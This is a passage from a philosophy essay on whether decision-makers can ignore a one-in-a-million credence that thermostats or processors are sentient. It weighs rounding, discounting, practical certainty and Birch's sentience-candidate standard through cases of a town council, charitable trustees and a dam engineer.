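Discounting rules have well-known problems. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a devil who repeatedly offers to multiply your promised years of happy life by ten if you accept a 0.1 per cent cut in the chance of getting them. Each trade looks attractive, but accepting them all leaves you with a nearly hopeless gamble. To avoid that, you must refuse one of the trades or deny that "better than" is transitive. Kosonen objects that any threshold seems arbitrary, that some discounters see no difference between a tiny chance of a prize and no chance, and that a series of trades can leave discounters paying for something they could have kept for free. Ignored chances can also add up. If each of many asteroid defences has only a tiny chance of working, operators who ignore such chances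 will all do nothing, and the asteroid will hit. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes let their uncertainty about ancient Egypt affect which of two options is better, even though neither option can change what happened there. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that a discounter must either accept fanatical verdicts or have preferences that run in a circle.

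Two of Kosonen's objections apply equally to rounding. Any cutoff for rounding looks arbitrary, because evidence becomes vague gradually. A person who has rounded their credence in thermostat sentience to zero also expects no benefit from even a free precaution for thermostats. Barrington adds that people who ignore small risks become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. If someone gives thermostats a one-in-a-million chance of sentience and bricks one in a trillion, then rounds both to zero, they have no reason to protect a thermostat before a brick.

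Accumulation is less of a problem for thermostats than for asteroids. Each asteroid defence has its own chance of success, so many small chances can add up to a large one. But thermostats are probably either all sentient or all not sentient. If a million manufacturers each ignore a one in a million chance, the chance that any of them is harming a sentient thermostat is still about one in a million, though the harm they would do if thermostats were sentient does add up.

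When the probabilities are known, rounding only for lack of evidence works better than discounting every small probability. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some enormous N and pays that many dollars. Every result has a probability below the threshold, so a simple discounting rule excludes them all, although the game is clearly worth playing. Someone who rounds only for lack of evidence has no reason to round here, because they know each probability exactly.

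Someone who rounds once, rescales their other credences and then maximises expected value is still following the standard theory, so they also avoid the objections about ancient Egypt and circular preferences. If they round again before every choice, they can lose money through a series of trades, as a discounter can. Rethink Priorities also concludes that rounding for lack of evidence withstands the usual objections much better than discounting does. But it offers less protection, because someone who rounds only for that reason, and who puts no limit on the value of extra years, will accept every trade if the devil states the odds honestly.

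## Can the possibility be set aside while its credence stays above zero?

A judge who sends a defendant to prison will admit, if pressed, that the witnesses could all have lied, but she still sentences him as though he did it. This practical certainty, unlike rounding, seems to let a person keep a credence of one in a million in thermostat sentience and leave it out of their reasoning.

Two decisions show when the possibility can be set aside. A town council is replacing 2,000 thermostats in its schools and libraries, and compares the models on price, accuracy and reliability. The trustees of a charitable fund are asked to fund a programme to improve the welfare of 10^15 processors. The same money could instead help 1,000 people. If the processors are sentient, each would benefit one ten-thousandth as much as one of those people, so the programme would do as much good as helping 10^11 people.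 The councillors and trustees all put the chance that simple devices are sentient at one in a million.

### Moral certainty and negligible chances

Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713) calls something morally certain if its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody could notice the difference. Bernoulli thought people have to treat moral certainty as complete certainty because they can rarely be completely certain. He wanted magistrates to set the required probability, perhaps at 99 in 100 or 999 in 1,000, so that judges would have a constant standard. The council and the trustees would both easily meet that standard.

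In 1843 Antoine Augustin Cournot described events of infinitely small probability, such as a heavy cone coming to rest balanced on its tip, as physically impossible. Later writers turned this into Cournot's principle, according to which an event picked out in advance will not happen if its probability is very small. The principle connects probabilities with observation by letting scientists reject a theory when something happens that the theory made extremely improbable. They cannot use it this way for thermostat sentience, which nobody expects to observe.

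The mathematician Émile Borel thought that the level at which a probability becomes negligible depends on the scale, and put it at about one in a million for an individual and one in 10^15 for humanity as a whole. If a billion or more people each run a separate one-in-a-million risk, somebody will be unlucky. Processors, however, are probably all sentient or all not, so adding more of them raises the stakes but not the probability that any are sentient. The number of processors is therefore not a reason for the trustees to set a far lower level than the council.

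### Levi's serious possibilities

In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1999) starts from a person's full beliefs, which are what the person takes for granted. These determine which possibilities are open in an inquiry, and he calls those the serious possibilities. For example, someone estimating an unknown average takes it for granted that the answer is a single number before asking which number it is. Credences divide the person's confidence among the serious possibilities. If the councillors fully believe that thermostats feel nothing, sentience is not a serious possibility for them, and they can compare the models on price and accuracy alone.

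The trustees can reason in the same way, regardless of the number of processors. Anyone who adds a new full belief risks error, and Levi thinks the information gained must be valuable enough to justify that risk. He means the risk of believing something false, which is no greater with 10^15 processors than with one. A trustee could object that the consequences of the error should count too.

The drawback is that full belief, unlike practical certainty, requires a credence of 1 on Levi's view, so the trustees would have to give up their one in a million. Levi also doesn't think a credence of 1 is enough for full belief. He calls it only "almost certain" that a fair coin tossed forever will land heads at some point, because an endless run of tails remains a serious possibility. If the trustees were almost certain in this sense that thermostats aren't sentient, sentience would have a credence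 of zero but remain a serious possibility, so they still couldn't set it aside.

The view avoids dogmatism by distinguishing infallibility from incorrigibility, a distinction the philosopher Hansson discusses. Someone who treats a belief as infallible regards nothing that conflicts with it as a serious possibility, while someone who treats it as incorrigible rules out ever revising it. Levi holds that full beliefs should be treated as infallible but not as incorrigible. In his wider work, he says a settled question may be reopened when a new observation conflicts with the belief, or when a rival theory explains so much that it deserves fair consideration. If a theory implying that processors are sentient became the best account of human consciousness, the trustees could suspend their belief to assess the theory fairly.

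Critics find this hard to reconcile with certainty, because the trustees would think they were risking the loss of a true belief to consider a false one. Certainty may also lead people to stop looking for evidence. One of Levi's examples is the American government before the invasion of Iraq. Its leaders presumably regarded it as settled that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, so from their point of view the weapons inspectors had nothing left to find out.

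In *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi says that people who disclaim all certainty "deceive themselves". He may be right about the councillors, who might say "one in a million" only because someone asked for a number. But a person who really has that credence can't use Levi's account to ignore it.

### Belief as a habit of reasoning

*Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) describes a way to set a possibility aside without changing its credence. On this account, believing a claim involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning, though special circumstances can override that disposition. Treating a claim as true means comparing one's options as one would on the supposition that it is true.

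They give the example of Renzo, who has to return a DVD before the store closes. An express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. Another train costs $2 but has an even chance of not stopping near the store, in which case he will pay a $5 fine. The second train therefore costs him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express. Suppose there is also one chance in 10,000 that the scanner will reject his ticket and he will have to buy another. Including this possibility doubles the number of cases he has to consider and changes the average costs to $3.0003 and $4.5002, but he still takes the express.

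Renzo could also be mugged, or the fares could have changed. If he considered every possibility he gives some credence, the store would close before he had decided. He also can't first work out which chances are safe to ignore, because he would have to ignore some chances while working that out. Ross and Schroeder conclude that limited thinkers need to treat some uncertain claims as true without reasoning about whether to do so.

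This describes the council well. If a sentient thermostat has one ten-thousandth of a human's moral weight, the expected weight of all 2,000 is one five-millionth of a human's. The councillors are right to leave sentience out without doing this calculation first.

Sometimes we have to override the habit, as another of their examples shows. Hannah tells Sarah that the sandwich on the right is almond butter and the one on the left is peanut butter. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah points to the sandwich on the right. When her nephew visits, she gives him tuna instead, because he has a severe peanut allergy. Her evidence about the sandwiches is the same, but a mistake could now kill him. Some philosophers conclude that in the second case she no longer knows which sandwich is which because, on their view, you know a claim only if you could rationally act as if it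 were true.

The trustees are in the same position as Sarah was with her nephew. Here is the programme's value at a credence of one in a million, compared with the value of helping 1,000 people.

| Number of processors | Expected good of the programme | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | Helping 100 people | The 1,000 people |
| 10^13 | Helping 1,000 people | Neither |
| 10^15 | Helping 100,000 people | The processors |

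The trustees can treat it as settled that processors feel nothing if there are nine trillion processors, but not if there are eleven trillion, even though they have learned nothing new about what a processor feels. They therefore lose their certainty when they would need it to prevent swamping.

This problem is explicit in a rival account from Brian Weatherson, Dorit Ganson and others. They hold, roughly, that believing a claim means having enough credence in it that it is rational to act as if it were true. If rational action means maximising expected value, the calculation must already favour helping people before the trustees count as believing that processors feel nothing. Their belief could then never change the decision.

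Ross and Schroeder reject that account. They think a belief can affect the decision, but only while the harm a mistake could do isn't salient. Trustees who never thought about the number of processors would carry on as before until an application gave the number on its first page. The trustees might reply that a general habit of ignoring device welfare serves them well over a lifetime. Ross and Schroeder do suggest judging beliefs by the procedures behind them, which should balance the effort of thinking against the expected value of the resulting decisions. But at a credence of one in a million, a single mistaken refusal means helping 99,000 fewer people in expectation, which is a large loss for the thought it saves.

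### Credence one in a context

Some philosophers identify belief with a credence of 1, a view that Dodd (2017) traces through Levi to Bruno de Finetti. The usual objection is that people are completely certain of almost nothing. Roger Clarke replies, in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)*, that credences depend on context, so a person with the same evidence can have a credence of 1 in a claim in one context and a lower credence in another.

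In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability*, Greco connects this with limited thinkers' need to simplify. In his account, a thinker's beliefs determine which possibilities they consider, and they divide their credence among those possibilities. Anything true in all of them therefore gets a credence of 1. By "belief" he means a state that feels like knowing, not the hedge in "Yes, I believe so".

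What people are willing to assert is some evidence of what they believe in this sense. The holder of a lottery ticket will say that it will very probably lose, but not simply that it will lose. If someone asked a council officer whether the new thermostats suffer, the officer would answer "No", not "Very probably not".

On this view, the councillors' credence in thermostat sentience is, acceptably, zero for the purposes of the meeting. The trustees are considering sentience as a possibility because of their application, so their credence is positive and the swamping sum applies. A woman who sat on both bodies might have a credence of zero on Monday, one in a million on Tuesday and zero again on Wednesday, without learning anything about devices. Conditionalisation can't produce these changes, so they must come from the change of context.

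That may be a fair description of how people think, but it doesn't settle which context the trustees should be in. They could become certain again by refusing to consider the application, and would lose that certainty as soon as the applicants asked. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* rejects Clarke's appeal to context to defend the view that belief requires certainty. In Clarke and Staffel (2024), *Are Credences Different From Beliefs?*, Staffel asks for a distinction between mental states and the models that represent them. We could then say that the zero belongs to Monday's model, while the woman on both bodies remains slightly uncertain all week. A model can safely leave out a chance that wouldn't change the decision, but the trustees already know that this one would.

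### Should numbers reopen a settled question?

The trustees might object that they have been too accommodating. Perhaps only evidence should reopen a settled question, and the number of processors is no evidence about what any processor feels. If they had good reason to regard the question as settled when considering one processor, they still have it when considering 10^15.

An ordinary safety risk raises a problem for this rule. Suppose an engineer estimates from the records of similar dams that a dam has a one-in-a-million chance of bursting in any given year. The valley below is empty, so she treats the dam as sound and doesn't consider a second spillway. Years later, a city has grown up in the valley, and a burst would kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is now a tenth of a life a year, or ten lives over a century. She has no new evidence about the dam, but she should plainly consider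 a second spillway now, and a rule that stopped her from doing so would be dangerous.

The trustees can answer that a burst was a live possibility all along. The engineer had failure records and knew how water gets through or over a dam. The possibility was unimportant while the valley was empty, but it already had the right kind of evidence behind it. On this version of the rule, whether a possibility enters deliberation depends on the evidence, and once it has entered, the number of individuals at stake counts in full. The engineer therefore has to take the city into account, even though the trustees can ignore the number of processors.

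Even this is too strict about inquiry. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They had no record of anything similar, and few of them thought it likely. They did the calculations anyway, which indicated that it wouldn't happen. If the worst outcome had been minor property damage, the problem would not have been worth a week's work. High stakes can therefore justify investigating a possibility that has little evidence behind it. The physicists also had a way of finding out, which the trustees lack. A sensible rule would let the stakes influence what people investigate, but require some positive evidence before they take money from 1,000 people whose needs are not in doubt.

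### Birch's sentience candidates

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes a standard of this kind for public decisions. A system is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. Sentience doesn't have to be likely, but there must be a substantial body of positive evidence for it. Being unable to rule sentience out is not enough, because theories of sentience are still so immature that this test would exclude nothing.

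His most striking example is brain death. Doctors may remove organs from a registered donor whose brain has died, even if the heart is still beating and the spinal cord still works. If every living thing is sentient, the donor's body might still feel something. Courts hear disputes about whether the brain has really died, but they don't entertain the argument that a brain-dead body might feel. They exclude it even though the stakes are grave, since a mistake could mean operating on someone who feels it, and many other people's lives depend on the organs.

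The bar for taking possible sentience seriously can't be very high, because doctors have dismissed the possibility in a patient who could feel. Birch begins with Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. She later described pain and terror. Unlike a brain-dead donor, she had a living brain and cycles of sleep and waking, so there was a realistic possibility that she could feel.

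Thermostats and processors fail the first condition because they have no forebrain or midbrain, nor anything that a well-supported theory would count as equivalent. Birch points out that even integrated information theory, in the form that experiments on brains support, treats a region towards the back of the cortex as crucial. Applying the theory to a photodiode goes well beyond those experiments. He allows that AI systems could become candidates if they turn out to have the computational features that certain theories associate with sentience. Those features would be evidence about the particular system that has them, not about the fetching and decoding that every processor does.

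The trustees' applicants also struggle to meet the second condition, because they can't say whether a sentient processor would rather run faster or slower. Neither condition depends on how many devices exist, so if one processor fails, a million billion of them do too. The number matters only for systems that meet the conditions, when a citizens' panel or similar body decides which precautions are proportionate. That body might still decide to do nothing. Birch says, for example, that if dust mites became candidates, we might find no proportionate way to help them.

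He has a separate category, "investigation priorities", for systems that human activity affects and that are not yet candidates but might plausibly become candidates after more research. It includes spiders and nematode worms. To be included, a thermostat would need a plausible line of research that could make it a candidate, and nobody currently has one.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think the line between credible evidence and mere speculation is unclear. Some scientists interpret certain findings as evidence of sentience in plants and bacteria. Birch calls such views speculative, but he takes theories based on the midbrain seriously, which also have reputable opponents. He counts adult insects as candidates because they have a brain structure called the central complex, and leaves out larvae because theirs is not fully developed. He admits that other expert panels could disagree.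 Some of the animals he leaves out might be just as sentient as those he includes, but less studied.

This is a serious difficulty in the case of insect larvae, which are close to any line one might draw, whereas thermostats are far from it. But the objection also applies to what counts as evidence. A supporter of integrated information theory could say that the theory's successes with human brains are evidence about photodiodes, and that anyone who calls this evidence speculative is taking sides against the theory.

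In *Complexity is a cop-out*, the blogger jackmastermind, like Chalmers, wants anyone who calls a thermostat too simple to name the property it lacks and say why it matters. He imagines Helmut, who grew up among blue-eyed people and ignores the welfare of a brown-eyed stranger because everyone he knows to matter has blue eyes. Birch does name what is missing, but a critic could say that his evidence comes from creatures with brains, much as Helmut's came from people with blue eyes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because doctors can watch people lose consciousness when particular parts of the brain stop working and regain it when those parts recover, whereas Helmut has never seen anyone stop mattering when their eyes changed colour. The medical cases are evidence that those parts matter in people, but they can't rule out a wholly different basis for sentience elsewhere.

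### How much weight does it deserve?

In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding agrees that nobody can definitively rule out suffering in bacteria or electrons. But he thinks that when we set priorities, we should instead ask whether such suffering is probable and weighty enough to deserve any meaningful priority over other suffering.

He also offers evidence against it. People with certain genetic conditions seem never to feel pain or suffering, although their brains are full of particles, cells and information processing, so none of these seems to be enough for suffering on its own. Their bodies also regulate temperature and blood pressure by feedback, much as a thermostat regulates a room, so feedback alone doesn't seem to be enough either.

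Someone might object that such a person's brain contains suffering that they can't access. Vinding replies that the processes they can access also involve countless particles and signals, and those don't hurt. This reply works well against the view that all matter suffers, but less well against the view that thermostats do. The loops that regulate blood pressure mostly operate outside awareness, so a person's reports provide little evidence about them. Vinding's argument is a reason to lower the credence in thermostat suffering, but it doesn't show how far to lower it.

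He also warns against considering only one remote possibility. Attention to simple systems could increase suffering overall, perhaps by distracting people from worse problems or by making those who care about suffering look absurd. The future could also contain astronomical numbers of beings in obvious torment, a risk he finds much less speculative than suffering in bacteria. The trustees should therefore compare the processor programme with other long shots as well as with helping 1,000 people.

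This might well defeat the programme, but only by replacing its small probability and vast number with different ones. Trustees who objected to remote possibilities crowding out actual people would still see the 1,000 people go without the money. Vinding mentions another view, that no amount of slight discomfort is as bad as one case of extreme suffering. This would stop the crowding out if devices could feel only slight discomfort. It changes which outcomes count as worse, and doesn't depend on whether anyone is practically certain of anything.

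### Is practical certainty a discounting rule?

Someone who treats a claim as true, in Ross and Schroeder's sense, evaluates their options by assuming it is true. A discounter does the same with the claim that very improbable outcomes won't happen. If both leave out the same possibilities, they calculate in the same way, so they can differ only in how they choose what to leave out.

Bernoulli set possibilities aside according to how small their probability was, so his moral certainty amounts to a discounting rule. Everyday practical certainty seems to work differently. A lottery player with one chance in ten million doesn't regard it as settled that the ticket will lose. The same player may unthinkingly rely on the newspaper's report of the winning numbers, although misprints are much more common than jackpots. Ross and Schroeder make a similar point with an imaginary man, Quirin, who treats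 a claim as true if his credence in it is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but as merely very probable if his credence is higher. The example shows that being disposed to treat a claim as true is different from having a credence in it above some level.

Birch's standard doesn't select candidates by probability alone either. Sebo (2024) notes in *The Edge of the Moral Circle* that Birch defends no particular probability threshold but seems to have in mind one higher than Sebo's one in a thousand. Sebo thinks some of their differences may be only terminological. But under Birch's standard, a being with a one in a thousand chance of sentience could still fail to be a candidate if nobody knew enough to design precautions for it.

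The dam and the processors each have a probability of one in a million. Someone who ignores all probabilities below some higher threshold ignores both. Someone who decides by the kind of support a probability has counts the dam and leaves out the processors, as does someone who rounds down only for lack of evidence. Many people would want that result, but it treats two equal credences differently, so it needs a defence.

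One objection is that it counts the weakness of the evidence twice. If the trustees have considered everything and still give the possibility a credence of one in a million, they have presumably already allowed for how little evidence supports it. They can reply that two equal credences can differ in firmness. Someone might have a credence of one half that a coin will land heads because they have watched ten thousand tosses, or because they know nothing about the coin. The engineer's figure resembles the first case and the trustees' figure the second.

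The reply shows that there is a difference, but not that the difference justifies ignoring the processors. A person who knows nothing about a coin doesn't treat heads as impossible. If "one in a million" was only a guess, the trustees might do better to admit that they have a range of credences, which could permit them to refuse the application without treating anything as settled. If it is their actual credence and they refuse only because it is poorly supported, they depart from expected value just as a discounter does, though they avoid the discounter's mistake about the dam. And because they keep their credence of one in a million, later evidence could both raise it and give the possibility the support it now lacks.
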